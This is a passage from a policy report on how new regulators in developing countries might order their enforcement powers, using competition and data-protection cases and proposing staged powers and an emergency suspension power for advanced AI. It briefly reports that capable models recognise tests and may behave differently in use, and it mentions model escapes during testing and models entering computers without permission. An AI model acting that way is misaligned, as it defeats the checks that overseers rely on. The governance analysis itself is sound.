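The authorities wrote more about finding and keeping skilled staff than about any other problem. Israel's lawyers and economists reached the top of their pay scale in three or four years and then left for private firms. Raising salaries helped at least one authority, in central Europe. It won permission to pay above civil service rates, as the central bank did, and a recruitment drive aimed partly at citizens working abroad increased its senior staff by half. If trained people keep leaving, as they did in India and South Africa, higher pay helps a new regulator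 more than another training course.

Slow courts were common too. Panama's authority took nine monopoly cases to court between 1997 and 2005 and received one final decision. In 2001 Jamaica's Court of Appeal found that the structure of the Fair Trading Commission, which both investigated and judged, lent itself to unfair hearings. India's and Pakistan's experience is fairly ordinary. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos estimate that most competition authorities spend at least a decade defending every important power, and that rulings from the highest court can easily take two decades.

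The ICN survey gives more support to early enforcement than Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos do. Jamaica's authority spent most of its first eleven years on consumer complaints and consent agreements, and admitted that it appeared ineffectual. The Dutch authority reported that high fines had made companies aware of the law, and ICN suggested that this might be the most effective method of all. But this was the Dutch authority's own impression, and ICN collected the replies without testing or critiquing them. An update, *Lessons to Be Learnt from the Experience of Young Competition Agencies* (2019), also relied on a survey of member authorities.

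### The argument for doing less

Rodriguez and Menon (2016) argue in *The Causes of Competition Agency Ineffectiveness in Developing Countries* that competition authorities in developing economies should enforce much less than those in rich ones and, at least in the short term, pursue only agreements between rivals, above all price fixing. Their reason is the harm that mistaken enforcement can do. Where courts and credit markets work poorly, trade associations and family business groups help companies enforce contracts and find money, so an arrangement that looks like a cartel may do more good than harm.

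They add that secret private cartels are rare in these economies, which makes false accusations more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 arrangements look suspicious and only 50 of them harm competition. An authority that recognises 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the rest brings 40 sound cases and 95 unsound ones, so about 70 per cent of its cases are mistakes. If it insists on hard evidence, it might catch only half of the harmful arrangements but wrongly accuse 1 per cent of the others. It would then bring about 35 cases, and fewer than 30 per cent would be mistakes.

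The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on how rare harmful cartels are, and nobody has counted them. Focusing on price fixing has not been a safe choice for regulators either. Rodriguez and Menon recommend cases like India's largest cartel case, which the companies are still appealing, whereas Google paid in the kind of case they would avoid.

Many cartels in developing countries survive because the government protects them, and few competition laws let an authority prosecute the government. Outside competition law, TRAI and South Africa's Information Regulator ran into a similar limit when they took on their own governments.

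Legal powers alone do not remove these obstacles. *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (Raji, 2026) reports that about 44 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection laws by December 2025. Raji analysed the text of 20 of these laws and found compulsory audits, administrative and criminal sanctions, and provisions that apply to companies abroad. However, Nigeria's fines on Meta show how hard it is to collect from a foreign company even when the law covers it.

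### What the evidence can show

The nine regulators are in the table because they announced something large enough for newspapers and law firms to write about, so they are not a random sample. Regulators that persuade companies by phone or never act leave no judgments, so the cases overstate conflict and probably understate both quiet success and complete inactivity. The ICN survey has the opposite bias, because an authority with no staff is unlikely to answer a questionnaire about its challenges.

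Nine regulators are also too few to separate the possible causes. Leverage, courts, money, the type of breach and the order of powers could all matter. Even if each had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and nine regulators can cover at most nine of them.

Powers and capacity often grow together, so it is hard to tell which one helped. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos observe that the legislatures of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan gave their competition systems major upgrades, and that an authority that manages a small budget well is in a better position to ask for a larger one. A regulator that received strong powers late and then did well may already have been a good regulator. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos's approach has a similar weakness, because they sorted authorities into successes and failures knowing how each had turned out, and then looked for what the successes had done.

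Comparisons that hold most things constant are more useful. Pakistan's Commission collected far more with the same powers once it pushed its cases through the courts. Meta faced three Nigerian regulators within about a year, and the one with the firmest legal basis won. MTN paid the telecom commission, which controlled its licence, but fought the Attorney General, who had no such control. In all three comparisons, results varied greatly for reasons that had little to do with the order in which the regulators received their powers.

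These comparisons barely vary sequencing, so they do not prove that it is unimportant. Sequencing may also matter through the courts, because a regulator's first cases decide which questions judges answer first, and those answers carry over to later cases. TRAI's 1998 challenge to the government led to a ruling that also defeated private operators' complaints about licence penalties. A regulator that starts with a clear breach may get a helpful precedent with no extra legal effort.

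The share of fines collected is a convenient but poor measure of a regulator's success. Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos distrust counts of cases and fines because such counts reward leaders for launching spectacular cases that may collapse after those leaders have left. Aydin and Büthe (2016), in *Competition Law & Policy in Developing Countries*, point out that people disagree about what a competition law is for. It might aim at efficiency, development, rivalry between companies or political freedom, and a regulator could succeed at one and fail at another. Studies that test whether a competition law affects economic growth or foreign investment also face the problem of showing that the law caused any change they find.

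The amount a company paid can be a misleading guide to its conduct. MTN paid more than any other company in these cases, but it had disconnected the unregistered lines before the large fine. WhatsApp paid no fine in South Africa but still promised users there clearer information.

The breach itself can usually be measured. Gujarat's researchers measured pollution, and India's telecom regulator already tracks the share of calls that drop. Kenya's data protection office could ask a few thousand borrowers every year whether a lender had contacted their relatives or friends. The survey would be better evidence of the office's credibility with lenders than the fines in its accounts.

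## An order of powers for overseeing advanced AI

None of the nine regulators supervised anything quite like advanced AI, so a new AI authority in Africa or South Asia could not simply copy the best of them. Most developers are in the United States or China and hold no licence that a regulator in Nairobi or Dhaka could revoke, which makes their position closer to Meta's than to MTN's.

The evidence is also harder to get. Kenya's borrowers had the lenders' threats on their own phones, but AI developers hold the records of how their models were trained and tested. Outside tests are less useful than they used to be, because the most capable models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use.

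Developers replace their leading models within months, so a decision about a model may come after the company has retired it. Some harms also cannot be undone. MTN could still disconnect unregistered SIM cards late, but nobody can recall a model once outsiders have copied its files.

### A fine without leverage

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces. Italy's data protection authority fined it €20 million in February 2022. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022), the authority also banned Clearview from collecting more images of people in Italy, ordered it to erase the ones it had, and told it to appoint a representative in the European Union.

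Guido Scorza, a member of the authority, told a conference in 2025 that Clearview had "disappeared" and never answered, IAPP reported. The company had not paid the fine or deleted the data, and no treaty obliges the United States to carry out an Italian decision. According to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025), Scorza's remaining plan was to notify the company officially with help from the US Federal Trade Commission and hope that an American judge would then enforce the decision.

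France fined Clearview the same amount in October 2022 and added €5.2 million after Clearview sent no proof of compliance, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's head had replied to the French that it had no clients or premises there and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. In the expected-penalty formula, *c* was zero in Italy, so a fine a thousand times larger would also have cost Clearview nothing.

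The Italian authority got very different results from companies that wanted Italian users:

| Company | Action in Italy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Fine of €20 million and an erasure order, February 2022 | No reply, payment or erasure by April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Temporary ban on ChatGPT, March 2023 | Privacy notice, opt-out from training and age checks within weeks |
| OpenAI | Fine of €15 million, November 2024 | Annulled in March 2026 |
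| DeepSeek | Block on its chatbot, early 2025 | Company denied that EU privacy law applied to it; block still in force in March 2026 |

OpenAI changed ChatGPT in response to the ban because it did not want to lose the Italian market. DeepSeek chose to stay out of Italy, but the block at least ended its official service there. Most developers of advanced AI want customers in many countries, so few would vanish as Clearview did. How much they would mind losing a small, poor market is much less certain.

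### Six stages

A legislature can grant most powers at once, since a later parliament may not want to add them, but delay large fines until the authority has its members in place and has published its procedures. The table gives an order for using the powers. Each stage continues after the next one begins.

| Stage | What the regulator does | Sign that it can add the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal basis and procedure | Settles whom the law covers, who hears a case and who signs | A mock case has gone from complaint to signed decision |
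| 2. Registration, incident reports and questions | Finds out who supplies and uses advanced AI in the country | The register covers the main suppliers and users |
| 3. First cases | Pursues missing reports and false statements | Several decisions have survived an appeal or the time limit for one |
| 4. Notices with deadlines | Orders corrections that it can check | Most companies comply on time |
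| 5. Fines | Punishes ignored notices and repeated breaches | Companies have paid |
| 6. Orders based on technical findings | Restricts or changes a model because of what tests show | |

The legal basis comes first because a mistake there can invalidate every later step. The Court of Rome annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI without considering whether the company had broken the law. As ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains, Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment in February 2024, which made Ireland the lead regulator. Italy fined the company nine months later. It argued that it could still punish earlier breaches, but the court held that it should have sent the whole case to Ireland. A regulator should therefore check its authority when it decides a case as well as when it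 opens one.

Disputes over a regulator's jurisdiction can take years to settle. Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. At the next hearing, in October 2026, judges were still considering how far the law reaches a foreign company with foreign clients (Rijo 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

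An AI law can reduce doubt about its reach by specifying which foreign companies it covers, such as any that offer a model to people in the country. The British government went further in October 2026 and proposed a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Such a clause settles whether the law applies to foreign companies but gives the regulator no more leverage over them.

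Registration can partly make up for the missing licence. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries may use only models whose developers have registered, a developer that ignores the register loses those customers, and the regulator needs to act only against local organisations. Registration should be free and quick, or companies in smaller countries may be unable to get the best models. Developers should also have to name a local representative and an address where they agree to receive decisions, so that the regulator doesn't need a foreign government to deliver them.

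The duties to report incidents and answer questions then give the regulator evidence that it could not collect alone. De Vos (2026) argues in *Regulating AI* that South Africa already has laws to apply when AI causes harm, and mainly lacks the evidence to apply them. The reporting duty should specify events that a clerk can recognise, such as a model entering someone else's computers without permission, a serious injury or the theft of a model's files.

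The first enforcement cases should need no technical judgement. If a developer announces an incident abroad that the reporting duty covers but has not reported it to the regulator, the announcement and the missing report prove the breach. If a company told the regulator in writing that no local customers were affected and a foreign authority later publishes a list that includes some, the two documents prove that the statement was inaccurate. The law should make an inaccurate statement a breach unless the company corrects it promptly, because proving an intention to lie would take much longer. Although these cases do not show that a model is safe, they make companies expect the regulator to check what they send it, and it needs accurate information at every later stage.

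Notices with deadlines come next because they require the regulator to say what the company must change. A notice should require something that an official can verify, such as adding a warning to a screen or supplying a missing test report. Nigeria's settlement with Meta included a promise of "best endeavours", which gives an official little to check. South Africa's experience suggests changing the usual notice so that a company that fails to file a report pays a small fixed fine at once. Otherwise, the company can wait for the regulator to notice without paying anything.

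Large fines should wait until the regulator can defend the amount. Luxembourg's administrative court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in March 2026, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law. The regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Fines can also be hard to collect, even in a rich country. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's data protection authority has announced about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, or 0.4 per cent, because a court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. A young authority would do better to impose a smaller fine on a company that has a local bank account or, as in Surat, has paid a deposit.

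Orders that depend on technical findings come last because they involve all the difficulties at once. The regulator needs rare experts, the developer holds most of the evidence, the model may have detected that it was being tested, and a newer model may replace it before the appeal. By then, the regulator would have several years of incident reports showing how the models behaved in use.

### Eight investigators

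The order matters most when staff are few. Suppose an authority has eight investigators, each working 50 weeks a year. If a company contests a case about the safety of its model, three of them might spend three years on it, a total of 450 weeks of work. A case over a missing report or registration might take one person two weeks, so the contested case would use as much work as 225 of these filing cases.

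The authority should not therefore avoid the contested case for ever. Few countries have 225 missing reports worth pursuing at any one time, and a backlog shrinks as companies learn that the regulator notices. Over four years, the authority has 32 investigator-years and could divide them like this:

| Work | Amount | Investigator-years |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures and a mock case | | 2 |
| Reading registrations and incident reports | One person throughout | 4 |
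| Filing cases | 200, at two weeks each | 8 |
| Notices with deadlines | 30, at ten weeks each | 6 |
| Joint tests, audits and foreign findings | | 3 |
| One contested technical case, from the second year | Three people for three years | 9 |
| Total | | 32 |

The authority has enough staff for one contested case, but a second would take more investigator time than all 200 filing cases. The plan also has no slack. If two investigators leave each year and each post stays empty for six months, the authority loses four investigator-years, half of what it set aside for filing cases. Some small cases will also grow. If ten of the 200 companies go to court and each lawsuit takes ten more weeks of investigator time, the authority loses another two investigator-years. Even this estimate may be optimistic, since Pakistan's Dalda Foods fought a simple demand for information all the way to the Supreme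 Court.

### Borrowed capacity

A small authority can use other people's staff, but each arrangement gives someone else influence over what it finds out.

Joint testing gives a regulator access to engineers it could not hire. Singapore has tested language models with Japan, and IAPP quotes a Singaporean official as saying that a small nation cannot take a "take it or leave it approach" with global companies. A regulator from Kenya or Bangladesh could send two people to work with an AI safety institute, where they would learn how testers run an evaluation. But the institute would probably choose the models and the risks, and it might never prioritize testing how a model handles Swahili or Bengali. If it depends on developers for voluntary access, as Britain's does, it may also have to limit what its partners can publish or use in a case.

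Regional bodies could share the cost. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) suggests a Latin American network modelled on the Pan American Health Organization. Informal contacts cost even less. The Cayman Islands, with 89,000 people and no AI regulator, plans to train its existing financial regulator and ombudsman for the work. Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit* describes building a network of experts there that includes officials from Singapore, Malta and the Isle of Man. Such a network can give advice but can't supply investigators.

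Foreign regulators' findings can save the authority years of investigation, but relying on them means following those regulators' timetable. Several European authorities opened investigations of ChatGPT in 2023, and all but Italy's handed the case to Ireland once it became the lead regulator. By March 2026, no authority other than Italy's had published a final decision about the chatbot's launch. A foreign finding also applies foreign law, so a local court will probably want the authority to reach its own conclusion. The safest approach is to ask the developer whether the same fault exists in the authority's own country and base the case on the answer.

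A regulator gains the most leverage from duties on local deployers, the organisations that build on or use someone else's model. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that a state can punish deployers without help from abroad, and that many are small enough not to overwhelm a regulator. Deployers that follow the rules have a reason to report competitors that don't. They also want safer models and a developer that shares the liability.

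A regulator could require a bank that answers customers with a foreign model to register the system, log what it does, report incidents and be able to switch it off. The bank's contract could require the developer to report faults to the bank, which would then have to pass them on to the regulator. The developer has a commercial reason to answer the bank even if it never answers the regulator.

The regulator would then depend on what deployers know and choose to report, and a clinic that pays for a chatbot cannot inspect how it works. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot reduce every risk. For the remaining risks, they propose that states form coalitions and influence international technical standards, since standards bodies usually give each country one vote. This approach is slow, and countries still need to pay experts to attend the meetings.

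Many people also use a foreign chatbot directly, with no local deployer, so a regulator can turn to the companies that distribute it. An EU ban on apps that make fake nude images took effect on 2 December 2026, and the European Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A smaller country may get a slower answer from an app store, but it can also turn to the phone operators it licenses.

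Third-party audits let the industry pay for checks, but given the results of the Gujarat trial, a regulator should expect little from them unless it controls how auditors are chosen and paid. That control is harder to achieve with advanced AI because few firms are qualified to do the audits, and most of those will want other work from the same developers. An authority could start with audits of deployers' logs and shutdown procedures, which more firms can check.

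### Whether there is time

Anyone who expects AI to become dangerous within two or three years will find a four-year plan far too slow. Another problem is that tit-for-tat and the enforcement pyramid both assume the regulator and the company will deal with each other again, so that punishing the first breach can prevent a second. This reasoning fails if the first breach is a catastrophe.

That objection is right about catastrophes, but skipping stages has not made regulators faster. The Italian authority fined OpenAI about twenty months after it first blocked ChatGPT, and a court annulled the fine sixteen months later. After three years, the legality of the training was still undecided. The urgent measures took weeks. In August 2024, Ireland's authority asked the High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended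 in September. Urgency is therefore a good reason to use temporary orders early, but not to begin with a large fine.

The early stages can also be quick. The EU's AI Office sent its first questions three weeks after its powers took effect, and a reporting duty can start as soon as the authority has an email address for receiving reports. If the danger seems close, the authority should shorten the preparation and have its first engineer check that hospitals, banks and power companies can keep working without their AI systems. A contested fine is unlikely to be the most urgent use of nine investigator-years, whatever the threat.

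A small regulator also has little influence over what a developer does in its own laboratory, while the developer's home government has far more. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two of its newest models, and the company disabled them for everyone the same day. No authority in Africa or South Asia has that kind of power, however it sequences its powers.

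### A power to suspend from the first day

What remains is the case in which a system is visibly doing serious harm and the authority has barely opened. For that, it needs a power to suspend the system temporarily, separate from the six stages. Unlike a lasting order based on tests, an emergency suspension can rest on facts that anyone can see and end before a full investigation would have begun. Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT was one such suspension, and other governments have tried it since:

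| Suspension | Reason | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of women and children | About three weeks | Written commitment from X |
| Malaysia, Grok, January 2026 | The same | Nearly two weeks | Promises of further safeguards |
| United States, two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Possible way around cybersecurity safeguards | 18 days | Government withdrew the order |

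The Grok cases are the most relevant to regulators with few engineers because the images themselves were the evidence. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reported that the two countries were the first to block the chatbot. The Philippines followed within days. The three governments presented the blocks as conditional on the companies meeting local law and adding stronger safeguards (RSIS, 2026). Indonesia kept the option of suspending Grok again (RTHK, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). Three countries acting within a week probably put more pressure on the company than one would have, though the wider international outcry makes it impossible to say how much.

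The American case shows how such a power can go wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so customers everywhere lost access to the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order, and according to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but without published reasons, outsiders could not judge whether the danger was real or why it had passed 18 days later.

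A government could also use the power for reasons unrelated to safety, such as silencing a chatbot before an election or protecting a state-owned competitor. Nigeria's 2021 ban on Twitter, whose settlement terms remain secret, is a reason to take this risk seriously. Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts, according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

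The opposite risk is that the regulator makes a threat and never carries it out. If it publicly warns that it will suspend a popular service and then gives way, companies will take its other powers less seriously too. In September 2026, Britain's government declined to create an emergency shutdown power, saying that it "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). It argued that a block in Britain would do little if the same models remained available elsewhere.

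Whether that argument holds depends on the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model for two weeks costs a country's users $14 million, and that the model would otherwise have a 2 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of damage there in that time. The expected damage is $20 million, so the suspension is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 70 per cent of that. Blocking an app that makes fake nude images of local people might prevent close to that share of the harm. A local block would do almost nothing to stop a model running abroad from breaking into the country's power grid, so for that danger the regulator should spend its time on the grid's defences.

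Two American bills offer some ideas for limiting the power. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model or cut off particular users. Lieu's office describes a graduated response that starts with measures such as slowing a model down, and penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The FRONTIER Act would limit the first emergency order to 45 days and require the government to explain how the developer could get it lifted. Congress had passed neither bill by late November, when Lieu was pressing for action before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

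The definition of an emergency also needs care. Lieu's bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so according to Tom's Hardware, the escape of OpenAI's models in July would apparently not have triggered it. For a young authority, a short list of triggers would be safer than a general reference to serious risk. The list could include harm that any user can see, an incident the developer itself has reported, and a refusal to answer urgent questions within 48 hours.

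The authority would have to publish its reasons with the order, which would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The authority should suspend as little as will work, such as one feature or the use of a model in hospitals, and begin with licensed deployers, because it can be sure of making them comply. Deciding who issues the order and running an annual drill both take little staff time. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure. An authority with eight investigators could test it in a day by telephoning a bank and asking it to switch off its chatbot.
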